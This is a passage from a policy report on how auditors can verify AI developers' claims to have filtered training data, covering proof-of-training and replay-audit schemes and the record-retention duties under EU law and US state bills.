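where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. If the loss is 3.2 on held-out text and 3.0 on the document, memorization is 0.2. It should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document. Testing 1% of the documents in each stretch adds as little as 1.3% to the computation used for training. This figure does not include repeating any stretches that look suspicious.

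Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and used it to test four ways of cheating.

| Attack | What the developer does | What gives it away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another, to hide the second run's earlier data | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints show no memory of the data before it |
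| Interpolation | Fills that jump with weighted averages of the two runs | The averaged checkpoints have not memorized the data claimed for them |
| Data addition | Trains on undeclared documents along with the declared ones | The weights move unusually far in that stretch, and repeating it gives a different result |
| Data subtraction | Skips some of the declared documents | Too many of the declared documents show no memorization |

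Data addition is the attack that matters most for filtering claims, and the memorization test cannot detect it because the verifier does not have the undeclared documents. Only the size of the weight change pointed to it. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added computer code equal to 5% of the declared data in a stretch of training, and repeating that stretch exposed the addition. The added code was about 25 million tokens, roughly as much text as a few thousand scientific papers. In a commercial run of 10 trillion tokens with 100 checkpoints, the same amount would be 0.025% of a stretch, and its effect on the weights would very likely be too small to distinguish from noise.

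A developer could also add undeclared documents and leave out the same number of declared ones. This would keep the weight change normal, although the verifier might notice the missing documents. The tests that Choi and colleagues propose also miss small direct edits to the weights. Their seed-based defence does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of the data during training and the developer therefore cannot hash it in advance.

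### Snapshots taken by the chips

In these schemes, the verifier still relies on checkpoints that the developer chooses to hand over. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes getting independent evidence from the chips used for training. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, would pause the chip at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory, and store a hash of the copy where only the firmware can write. The developer would keep the copies and a transcript of every run, and give inspectors hashes of the transcripts.

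Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask for the transcript that led to the hashed weights. A developer who had deleted the transcript could not explain the hash, and Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. The scheme has an advantage over others because it reveals when a record has been deleted.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine if each chip saved a snapshot about every ten days. For a developer with 100,000 chips, they would need to examine 771 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations within a month of its end.

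The scheme has large gaps. Shavit did not resolve how to test whether a transcript is the original, and Proof-of-Training-Data only partly solves this problem. Firmware cannot reliably distinguish model training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that logging weights on chips was one to five years away.

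### ReplayAudit

The most complete recent system, *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), is for companies that pay a provider to fine-tune a model, meaning to train an existing model further on the companies' own data. *ReplayAudit* used a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, which keeps the checkpoints small.

Before training, the client and the provider fix the settings, the base model and the rules for the audit. For each training step, the provider records the loss, the size of the weight update, and hashes of the data and of the model's state before and after. Each record also includes a hash of the previous record, forming a chain. Every few steps, the provider saves the complete state, including the optimizer state and the position in the data. At the end, it seals the run by publishing the last hash in the chain and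 a Merkle root of all the records.

The auditor chooses steps at random only after the provider has sealed the run, so the provider cannot alter the records of just those steps to pass the check. For each step, the provider discloses the nearest earlier checkpoint and the data used after it, and the auditor repeats the training up to that step. The result must match the record bit for bit.

In the main test, Xia and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps and planted three violations: a false loss, a false update size and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps to check. The first seven passed, and the eighth failed because the provider had reported an update size of zero when the true figure was about 0.085. The audit stopped at this failure but still took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Separate checks aimed at the other two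 violations caught both.

Random checks often miss rare violations. If k of N steps are bad and the auditor checks s of them, the chance of picking at least one bad step is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. When the auditor checks ten steps out of 200, the chance is 5% for one bad step, 23% for five and 41% for ten.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by checking mainly steps with unusual jumps in the loss or the update size. In two cases where the provider had tampered with the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in each step, this cut the audit time for a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 49% and 67% at the same target of a 90% chance of picking a bad step. When the provider had skipped updates, the bad steps did not stand out and the audit took 38% longer. A batch of text with a few virology papers in it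 would probably not stand out either. Xia and colleagues also used their knowledge of which steps were bad to decide how many steps to check, which a real auditor could not do.

The prototype checks the hashes of the training batches but omits the design's Merkle proofs, which would show that each batch came from the agreed dataset and are important for verifying a filtering claim. A provider who openly commits to a harmful dataset passes the audit by design, so a verifier would still have to search the data. The experiments also ran for at most 300 steps, whereas pretraining even a small language model can take tens of thousands.

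The archive that accompanies *ReplayAudit* contains 1,689 source files, but it gives only the locations and hashes of 172 large checkpoint and state files. Readers can inspect the recorded verdicts and recalculate the published statistics, but they cannot repeat every audit from the archive alone, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who wants to repeat the audits that need these large files in three years will depend on the files still being at the listed locations.

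*SciCheck* leaves a similar gap to save storage. It publishes one Merkle root for the checkpoints from each pass through the data, and keeps only the checkpoints from the stretches of training drawn for checking. That is enough for an audit right after training, but a verifier with a new suspicion years later could not check a different stretch, because its checkpoints would be gone.

### Why repeated training gives different weights

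Repeated training runs differ slightly because computers round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice gets 1.00, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. A verifier who allows for these differences must accept near matches, and a dishonest developer can hide small changes within that tolerance.

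Xia and colleagues got exact matches by forcing a fixed order of operations, which made training a 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower. The auditor also needed the same type of chip and the same software as the provider. To run the check several years later, somebody would have to keep the software and find working chips of the same type.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn removed the dependence on matching chips. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens so that each step gives identical results on Nvidia chips, ordinary processors and Apple computers. They released the corpus, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Making the results identical made training about five times slower than with standard software, and computing the hashes reduced the speed by another 22%. Commercial developers seem unlikely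 to accept such a slowdown for their largest models.

With exact matching, an auditor could detect even one undeclared document, but only by repeating the step that used it. Later steps would pass because they follow correctly from the altered weights. The run had 80,957 steps, so if a developer had hidden documents in one of them, repeating 1,000 random steps would have only a 1.2% chance of including that step. For a 95% chance, auditors would have to repeat 95% of the run. Donaghy and colleagues suggest dividing the steps among many volunteers, which is sensible for a public model but would not work for a company that keeps its data secret.

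### Training outside the record

A developer can also train on undeclared data before the recorded run begins or after it ends. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would license training data and check that developers used nothing else. To rule out earlier training, the trust would test whether the starting weights look random. To rule out later training, it would give a hash of the checked model to the cloud company that hosts the released one, and the company would refuse to run any model with a different hash. The paper offers no reliable solution for a developer that uses its own computers and never shares the weights.

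The record therefore has to cover every change between pretraining and the weights that the developer releases, including fine-tuning and unlearning. Otherwise the verifier will have a complete account of a model that differs from the released one.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) aims to prove that a model was not trained on a given document, which is the question that matters most for filtering. Statistical checks of training data can usually show only that a model did use a document. The paper's method requires the developer to record quick fingerprints of the model's state at every training step.

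### Checking without seeing the secrets

Both Proof-of-Training-Data and ReplayAudit require the auditor to see training data and checkpoints, which a developer may regard as its most valuable secrets. Shavit suggested using a group of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer would first give the verifier only hashes of the files. Later it would load the files onto these computers, which would check them against the hashes, run the tests and release only the result. This would keep the files confidential, but the developer would still need to retain them.

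Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a trusted site. They prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result and reveal nothing else about its inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask questions about either and get answers with proofs. For example, an auditor might learn how many documents contain certain virology terms without reading any of them. The training proof would also rule out undeclared data, because it covers every step from the committed data to the final weights.

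The obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. Xia and colleagues cite 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step with a system called VeriLoRA, whereas an ordinary step in their own 7-billion-parameter runs took about 3.5 seconds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives proving times for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but these are estimates that add up separate measurements of individual operations on artificial data, with one text sequence at a time. They do not come from proving a complete training run. *OVIG* (2026) concludes that proof systems still require too much computation and are too difficult to deploy for the routine training of large models.

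Trusted hardware is much closer to practical use. Many processors can already run a program in a protected area and sign a statement about which code is running there. Guo and colleagues point out that this statement usually describes the program when it starts, not the data it later processes. They also note that attackers have repeatedly extracted secret keys from protected areas, which would let them sign false statements.

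The ExclaveFL system keeps its signing keys in separate hardware that no software can read, and signs a record of every step that transforms data. Each record contains hashes of the input, the code and the output. For a filtered model, one record could show that a particular filter version turned the raw corpus into the final corpus, and the next that the training code turned the final corpus into the weights. If the chain of records reaches the released model, undeclared data cannot have been used unless somebody has broken the hardware. Producing these records slowed training by less than 12%.

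Guo and colleagues built ExclaveFL for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data, rather than for the huge computing clusters of frontier developers. The full design needs small changes by chip manufacturers, so the team tested a slightly less secure version on existing AMD processors. The verifier also has to trust the chip manufacturer. The records contain only hashes, so the developer still has to keep the filter itself.

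None of this hardware can produce signed records for models that are already trained. For those models, the memorization test is probably the best option. Choi and colleagues found the expected pattern in the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI had trained without Choi's protocol. They could run the test because EleutherAI had published the intermediate checkpoints and the exact order of the training data.

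## What does EU law require AI developers to keep?

EU law requires AI developers to keep descriptions of their training data and safety measures, in most cases for ten years. It also gives regulators wide powers to inspect data, code and models. But no provision expressly requires developers to routinely keep the training dataset itself, the filter version or the pre-removal checkpoint. A lawyer could argue that the duty is implied, and the argument is stronger for training datasets than for filters or checkpoints.

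The main law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model such as GPT-6 Astra is a component, and an AI system is a product that uses a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Systems for certain sensitive purposes, including hiring and credit scoring, count as high-risk and have the most detailed recordkeeping rules. Filtering virology papers out of the training data is part of making a model, so the rules for models usually matter more for this report. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), both sets of rules cover any provider that sells into the EU, wherever it is based.

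### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act in July 2026. Its main effect on recordkeeping was to delay the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

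Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring program for private employers that was released in November 2027 and never redesigned might therefore never come under the rules.

The amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Omnibus did not change the wording of the main documentation and retention articles for models.

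### Documentation of general-purpose models

Article 53 of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the authorities on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. The provider must describe the data's type and provenance, the number of data points, how it obtained and selected the data, and its curation methods. The Act gives cleaning and filtering as examples of these methods. The provider must also describe how it detects unsuitable sources.

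The Act places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk, a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These providers must document evaluations, adversarial testing, and adaptations of the model such as alignment and fine-tuning. Unlearning very likely counts as an adaptation.

Annex XI requires a developer to describe its filtering, but not to keep the filter. The description can be fairly general. The annex does not list the filter's threshold, though an official might reasonably ask for it.

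If a provider releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights and architecture, it does not have to write the technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk. It still has to publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. This exemption is awkward because filtering matters most when anyone can download the weights and retrain the model.

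Article 53 sets no retention period. Its requirement to keep technical documentation "up to date" could even mean replacing an old description with a new one. Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The Act sets no such period for a provider based in the EU that makes the same kind of model.

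The Code of Practice mostly closes this gap for companies that sign it. The Code is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to documenting each model before release, for which they can use a Model Documentation Form. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* lists the topics, which include the architecture, intended uses and training methods. The form also covers the Annex XI questions on data, and the suggested length for most written answers is a few hundred words.

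When signatories update this documentation, they must keep the earlier versions until ten years after the model was placed on the market. This helps with later checks of filtering claims, because a company cannot quietly replace "we removed 8% of documents" with a vaguer sentence. Signatories must also protect the documentation from unintended alterations. A hash commitment would be an easy way to do that, but the Transparency Chapter does not prescribe a method.

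Read literally, the rule counts the retention period from the date the model first goes on the market, and updates do not restart it. If a company were still updating the same model in 2034, it could discard the documentation for that year's version after just two years. This matters little at present because companies replace their models often.

In 2025 Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. A developer that has not signed the Code must still comply with Article 53, but has made no promise about old versions.

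### What the Code adds for the most capable models

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is for providers of models with systemic risk. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a detailed description of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

The chapter lists filtering of training data as its first example of a safety mitigation, so it should cover a filter meant to keep out weapons biology. A developer could try to avoid this by calling its filter ordinary data cleaning. It would then have to provide only the shorter account in the Model Documentation, but it could no longer use the filter to argue that the model was acceptably safe.

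Signatories must also keep track of their main risk management decisions, including why they chose one mitigation over another. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* summarises the ten-year rule as covering detailed records of safety and risk management activities in general. The Code's text is less clear, because the sentence on ten years follows the list of descriptions, and the later passage on decisions does not state a retention period.

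Before releasing a model, each signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the training method and data in general terms, along with all safety mitigations and their limitations. The AI Office receives it unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The office therefore has its own dated copy of what the company claimed about its filter, which is useful even though it only describes the filter.

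In a few places the Safety and Security Chapter comes close to requiring signatories to keep artefacts. The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the signatory must supply many more if the AI Office asks later. A signatory that kept only the scores would have to run the evaluation again to provide these samples. The chapter does not specify how long afterwards the AI Office may ask.

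Another measure requires signatories, while a model is on the market, to give a suitable number of outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations for the risk in question, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. For a model that went through unlearning, that version could well be the checkpoint from before unlearning. But the measure only compares versions that the company has. If the company deleted that checkpoint, the version with the fewest mitigations might be the unlearned model without its refusal training, which evaluators could not use to find out what unlearning had removed.

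A recital states that information about the lead-up to a serious incident "is often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the company learns of the incident, so companies should document relevant information in advance. The corresponding measure requires signatories to keep their incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. It does not mention training data or earlier checkpoints.

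The chapter also allows companies to delete models. Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them, and there is no minimum time before deletion.

### High-risk systems

From December 2027, Article 11 will require a company that sells, for example, a program for ranking job applicants to write technical documentation before putting it on the market. Annex IV sets the contents, which are more specific than those for models. They include the provenance, scope and main characteristics of the training datasets, and how the company selected, labelled and cleaned the data. They also include test logs and signed, dated test reports, so the company must keep some original records of its testing.

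Under Article 18, the company must keep this documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The same period applies to the documents on its quality management system and its declaration that the system complies with the Act. EU countries must also make rules for keeping the documentation available if a provider goes bankrupt, but the rules for models have no such requirement.

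Article 19 requires providers to keep logs that are under their control for at least six months. These logs record events while the system is running, such as when somebody used it and what it did, so the article doesn't cover a log from a filtering run two years before release.

The Omnibus now lets small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger firms that EU law calls small mid-caps, give the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission will design. If the form is short, an inspector may later learn less about data cleaning at a small firm than at a large one.

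The Omnibus also lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but requires them to delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An auditor may therefore be unable to repeat the bias test later because the developer had to delete the data. Data protection law also limits how long developers may keep personal data of any kind.

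### What regulators can ask to see

Authorities can access much more than providers are required to keep. Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the training, validation and testing datasets that a provider used to develop a high-risk system, where they need it for their work. They can also see the source code, but only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and if checks based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient.

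Even this power would not cover all the evidence on a filter. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's adjustable parameters. The documents in the rejected set were never used this way, so they are probably not part of a training dataset. The final corpus is, but the company that has to comply often does not have it. For example, a firm that builds hiring software on another company's general-purpose model has its own fine-tuning data but no copy of the corpus used to train the model. The firm must have a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information and technical access it needs to comply, which could in principle cover the corpus.

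Under Article 91, the Commission can request a general-purpose model provider's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and demand access, including to source code.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access may include the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the provider cannot watch how the evaluators test its model. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings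 Implementing Act*.

With such access, evaluators could run most of the tests that need only the released model, including further training on unrelated text. To compare it with an earlier version, they would also need that version. The regulation does not mention the corpus, the filter or previous checkpoints. A request for "additional information" under Article 91 could cover them, and employee-level access might too, but the provider cannot supply files that no longer exist.

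The Commission has five years from a provider's conduct to fine it. Each step in an investigation, such as a request for documents, restarts the five years, normally up to a maximum of ten. If a company gives false information about its filter in October 2026, the Commission could fine it until October 2031, or as late as October 2036 if it keeps investigating. The company's written description should still exist in 2036 if it signed the Code, but the implementing regulation does not require it to keep the filter itself even until 2027.

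### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, soon after the Commission got these powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional obligations. The firm describes the approach before August as very cooperative.

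More than thirty providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went particularly to companies that had not published the required summary of their training content.

On 11 September, a Commission spokesman was asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

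These accounts describe requests for answers and documents, but none mentions a demand for a corpus, a filter or an old checkpoint. This is unsurprising at such an early stage, because Article 91 requests normally come before an evaluation. A request does offer some protection, since a company that then deletes the requested material risks a fine for failing to supply it.

### The new power to order retention

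The Omnibus's most important change to record retention is in the new Article 75a, under which the AI Office may oblige a company to retain "all data and documents deemed to be necessary" to assess whether it complies with the Act. This is the first provision in the Act that allows a regulator to prevent deletion, and its wording closely resembles that of a power the Commission already had under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A company that ignores an order can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher).

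The power covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT fits the first description, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. But the AI Office can use the power only when supervising the system. The duties that make a biology filter relevant, such as reducing systemic risk, apply to the model and are in a different chapter of the Act.

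The AI Office's power to order retention is well suited to one kind of filtering claim. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that can foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A recital names data cleaning as one possible safeguard. If the provider of an image generator defended itself by saying it had cleaned the training data, the AI Office could order it to keep the corpus and the filter, because both would be evidence of whether the system complied.

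In the case of a virology filter, the AI Office would have to argue that it needed the model's training records to judge the chatbot. A court might accept this in some cases, because the same company made both the model and the chatbot. However, the company would have good grounds to object that legislators included the power in the rules for systems but not in the rules for models.

The Commission might also be able to order a model provider not to delete files. The implementing regulation lets it order interim measures against providers in urgent cases, though the only example given is keeping a model off the market. The Commission would first need preliminary grounds for finding an infringement and an urgent risk to health, safety or another public interest. In a dispute over old filtering claims, it might need the files to establish those grounds.

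### Does the Act imply a duty to keep the files?

The best argument for an implied duty starts from Article 74, which gives a right to "full access" to training datasets. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, often interprets EU law so that its provisions remain effective, and this right would have little effect if a provider could delete the datasets the day after release. Article 17 supports this reading because it requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures for managing data, including data filtration and retention. Providers must also be able to demonstrate on request that their systems meet the Act's requirements, and it would be hard to demonstrate that a system meets the requirements on data quality without the data.

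For general-purpose models, the argument relies on Article 91, which requires providers to supply the additional information that the Commission needs. The Commission can fine them for incorrect or incomplete answers, and a company that has deleted its filter cannot reliably answer a detailed question about what the filter removed. The Code also requires signatories to retain their documentation as evidence of compliance, and one could argue that a claim about filtering is weak evidence if nobody can check it.

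Article 18 of the AI Act lists the documents that a provider must keep for ten years. Datasets are not on the list, although Article 74 mentions them by name, which suggests that the legislators left them out deliberately. A company could also satisfy Article 17 with a written procedure for deleting training data after six months, because the article requires a procedure but sets no minimum retention period.

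The 2026 amendments weaken the case for an implied duty to keep all the data needed to assess compliance, because the AI Office would hardly need a new power to order companies to keep data they already had to keep. The Commission also accepts in its July 2025 guidelines that some information about the training data may no longer be available for models released before August 2025. It asks the provider to disclose and justify the gap, and does not treat the loss itself as a breach.

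Fines are also a difficulty, because EU law generally requires that a company be able to tell from the text of the law what conduct could lead to a penalty. A company could not tell from Articles 74 or 91 whether to keep a corpus for one year or ten, or whether the duty includes rejected documents.

The reply seems stronger overall. A court could plausibly find that deleting a high-risk system's datasets while the system is still on sale defeats Article 74, so a careful company would keep them at least until sales end. The case for a duty to keep the filter version is weaker, since no access provision names it, and the case is weakest for the pre-removal checkpoint, which was never on the market. No court can have ruled on this for high-risk systems, because the duties for those systems do not yet apply.

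### Evidence in product liability cases

The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, may give companies another reason to keep records. It lets people claim compensation from manufacturers, without proving negligence, for injuries and certain other damage caused by defective products. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. GPT-6 Astra went on the European market in September, so the 1985 directive still applies to it unless a later change is substantial enough to make it count as a new product.

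Suppose a chatbot released in 2027 explains how to make a toxic gas at home, and the user's neighbour is injured. The developer had advertised that it filtered such instructions out of the training data. If the neighbour sues and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets, and could include the filter and the records of its use.

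If the developer fails to disclose evidence it was required to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective. The developer can try to rebut this presumption. The claimant still has to prove the injury and, usually, that the defect caused it.

The outcome is less clear if the developer deleted the filter in 2028 and the neighbour sues in 2030. On a literal reading, the filter is no longer at the developer's disposal, so the developer has not failed to disclose anything and the presumption does not apply. A claimant would answer that the presumption exists to encourage disclosure, and that on this reading developers would benefit from deleting evidence early. National courts will have to decide, and their rules on destroyed evidence may lead to different results in different countries.

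The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the technical complexity of the case makes it excessively difficult to prove and the neighbour shows that it is at least likely. The developer would then need evidence to rebut the presumption, and the deleted filter might have been its best evidence. The court must also presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Failing to build in the logging that EU law requires can count as such a breach.

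The Directive does not require developers to keep anything. Claims can generally start up to ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A developer confident in its filter therefore has a good reason to keep it for a decade, while one with doubts may be more inclined to delete it, particularly if courts adopt the literal reading.

The table sets out the duties, with the artefacts in the last rows.

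| Record | Duty | Period | Holder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model, including how the provider filtered the data | AI Act, Articles 53 and 54, Annex XI | None stated for the provider; 10 years after market placement for the EU representative of a non-EU provider | Provider and representative |
| Earlier versions of the Model Documentation | Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter | Until 10 years after market placement | Signatory |
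| Detailed description of safety mitigations and evaluations | Code of Practice, Safety and Security Chapter | At least 10 years after market placement | Signatory whose model has systemic risk |
| Documentation of serious incidents | Code of Practice, Safety and Security Chapter | At least 5 years from the document or incident, whichever is later | Signatory whose model has systemic risk |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | AI Act, Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | 10 years after market placement | System provider |
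| Logs of a high-risk system in use | AI Act, Article 19; same starting dates | At least 6 months | System provider, if it controls the logs |
| Data and documents named in a retention order | AI Act, Article 75a | Not fixed in the Act | Company whose AI system the AI Office supervises |
| Final corpus | No express duty to keep it; authorities may inspect the training datasets of high-risk systems | None | Developer, if it chooses |
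| Raw corpus and rejected set | No express duty | None | Developer, if it chooses |
| Filter version | No express duty; signatories must describe the filter if it is a safety mitigation | None for the filter itself | Developer, if it chooses |
| Pre-removal checkpoint | No express duty | None | Developer, if it chooses |

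## What do laws and bills in the United States and other countries require?

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier AI developers to keep certain documents for at least five years. As in the EU, none of these laws expressly requires developers to keep the training corpus, the filter version or the pre-removal checkpoint. American legislators came closest with a clause requiring developers to keep safety test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. California's governor vetoed the first bill that contained it. New York enacted it in December 2025 but appears to have dropped it in March 2026.

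There is no comparable federal law. The most relevant proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | What the developer must keep | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Safety protocol, audit reports, and records of safety tests detailed enough to repeat them | Availability of the model plus 5 years |
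| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed | Signed December 2025, replaced March 2026 | Safety protocol, and records of safety tests detailed enough to repeat them | Deployment plus 5 years |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years |
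| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Unredacted audit report | Deployment plus 5 years |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Unredacted audit report | Deployment plus 5 years |
| | | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years from publication |
| | | Assessment reports and the materials supporting them | 5 years from the end of the assessment |

### Redacted information

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted information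 for five years.

New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same five-year retention period for redacted information.

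Suppose a company writes in its report that it removed every document scoring above 0.3 on its third biology classifier, about 2% of the corpus, and redacts the threshold and the percentage. It has to keep those two numbers for five years, but it may delete the classifier the next day. A company that writes only that it "filtered the data for safety" has nothing to redact, so the rule doesn't require it to keep anything. The rule therefore preserves the most information from developers that write the most detailed reports, and gives other developers no reason to add detail.

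Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A false claim to have filtered out weapons biology could well break this rule. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. But the attorney general would need to know what the filter did to prove the claim false, and the law lets the developer discard the best evidence of that.

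### The clause on repeatable tests

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before releasing one, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer also had to record its tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests, and keep these records while the model was available and for five years afterward.

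Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He did not cite recordkeeping as a reason. Wiener's narrower 2025 bill, SB 53, left the clause out.

An earlier print of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, has almost the same wording as SB 1047. It would require developers to record the specific tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Developers would have to record this information only "as and when reasonably possible", which gave them some leeway. The same draft set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

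These records would have helped outsiders check claims about unlearning. Suppose a developer gave its model 500 virology questions before and after unlearning, and reported that the score fell from 60% to 27%. Under the clause, it would have had to keep the questions, accompanying instructions, scoring rules and results. An outsider with access to the released model could repeat the test three years later to check the 27% score. Checking the 60% score would require the checkpoint from before unlearning, but the clause did not make developers keep the models they had tested. The clause also covered only assessments of the model, so it probably did not apply to tests of the filter on sample documents.

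Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after agreeing with the legislature on changes, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the entire earlier article and replaced it. The earlier clause on test records therefore survived only if the new article repeats it, which is very unlikely. DWT's detailed list of duties under the new article includes nothing on test records, and neither do the matching duties in SB 53. The only retention period either law firm mentions is five years for redacted information.

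Hochul gave general reasons for the change. According to DWT, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" in her memorandum on signing the original Act. The amendment also brought New York's law closer to California's, which makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states. Lack of specificity seems a weak objection to this clause, which named the records, their purpose and the retention period. The objection applies somewhat to the words "sufficient detail", since experts could easily disagree about how much detail is needed to repeat a test.

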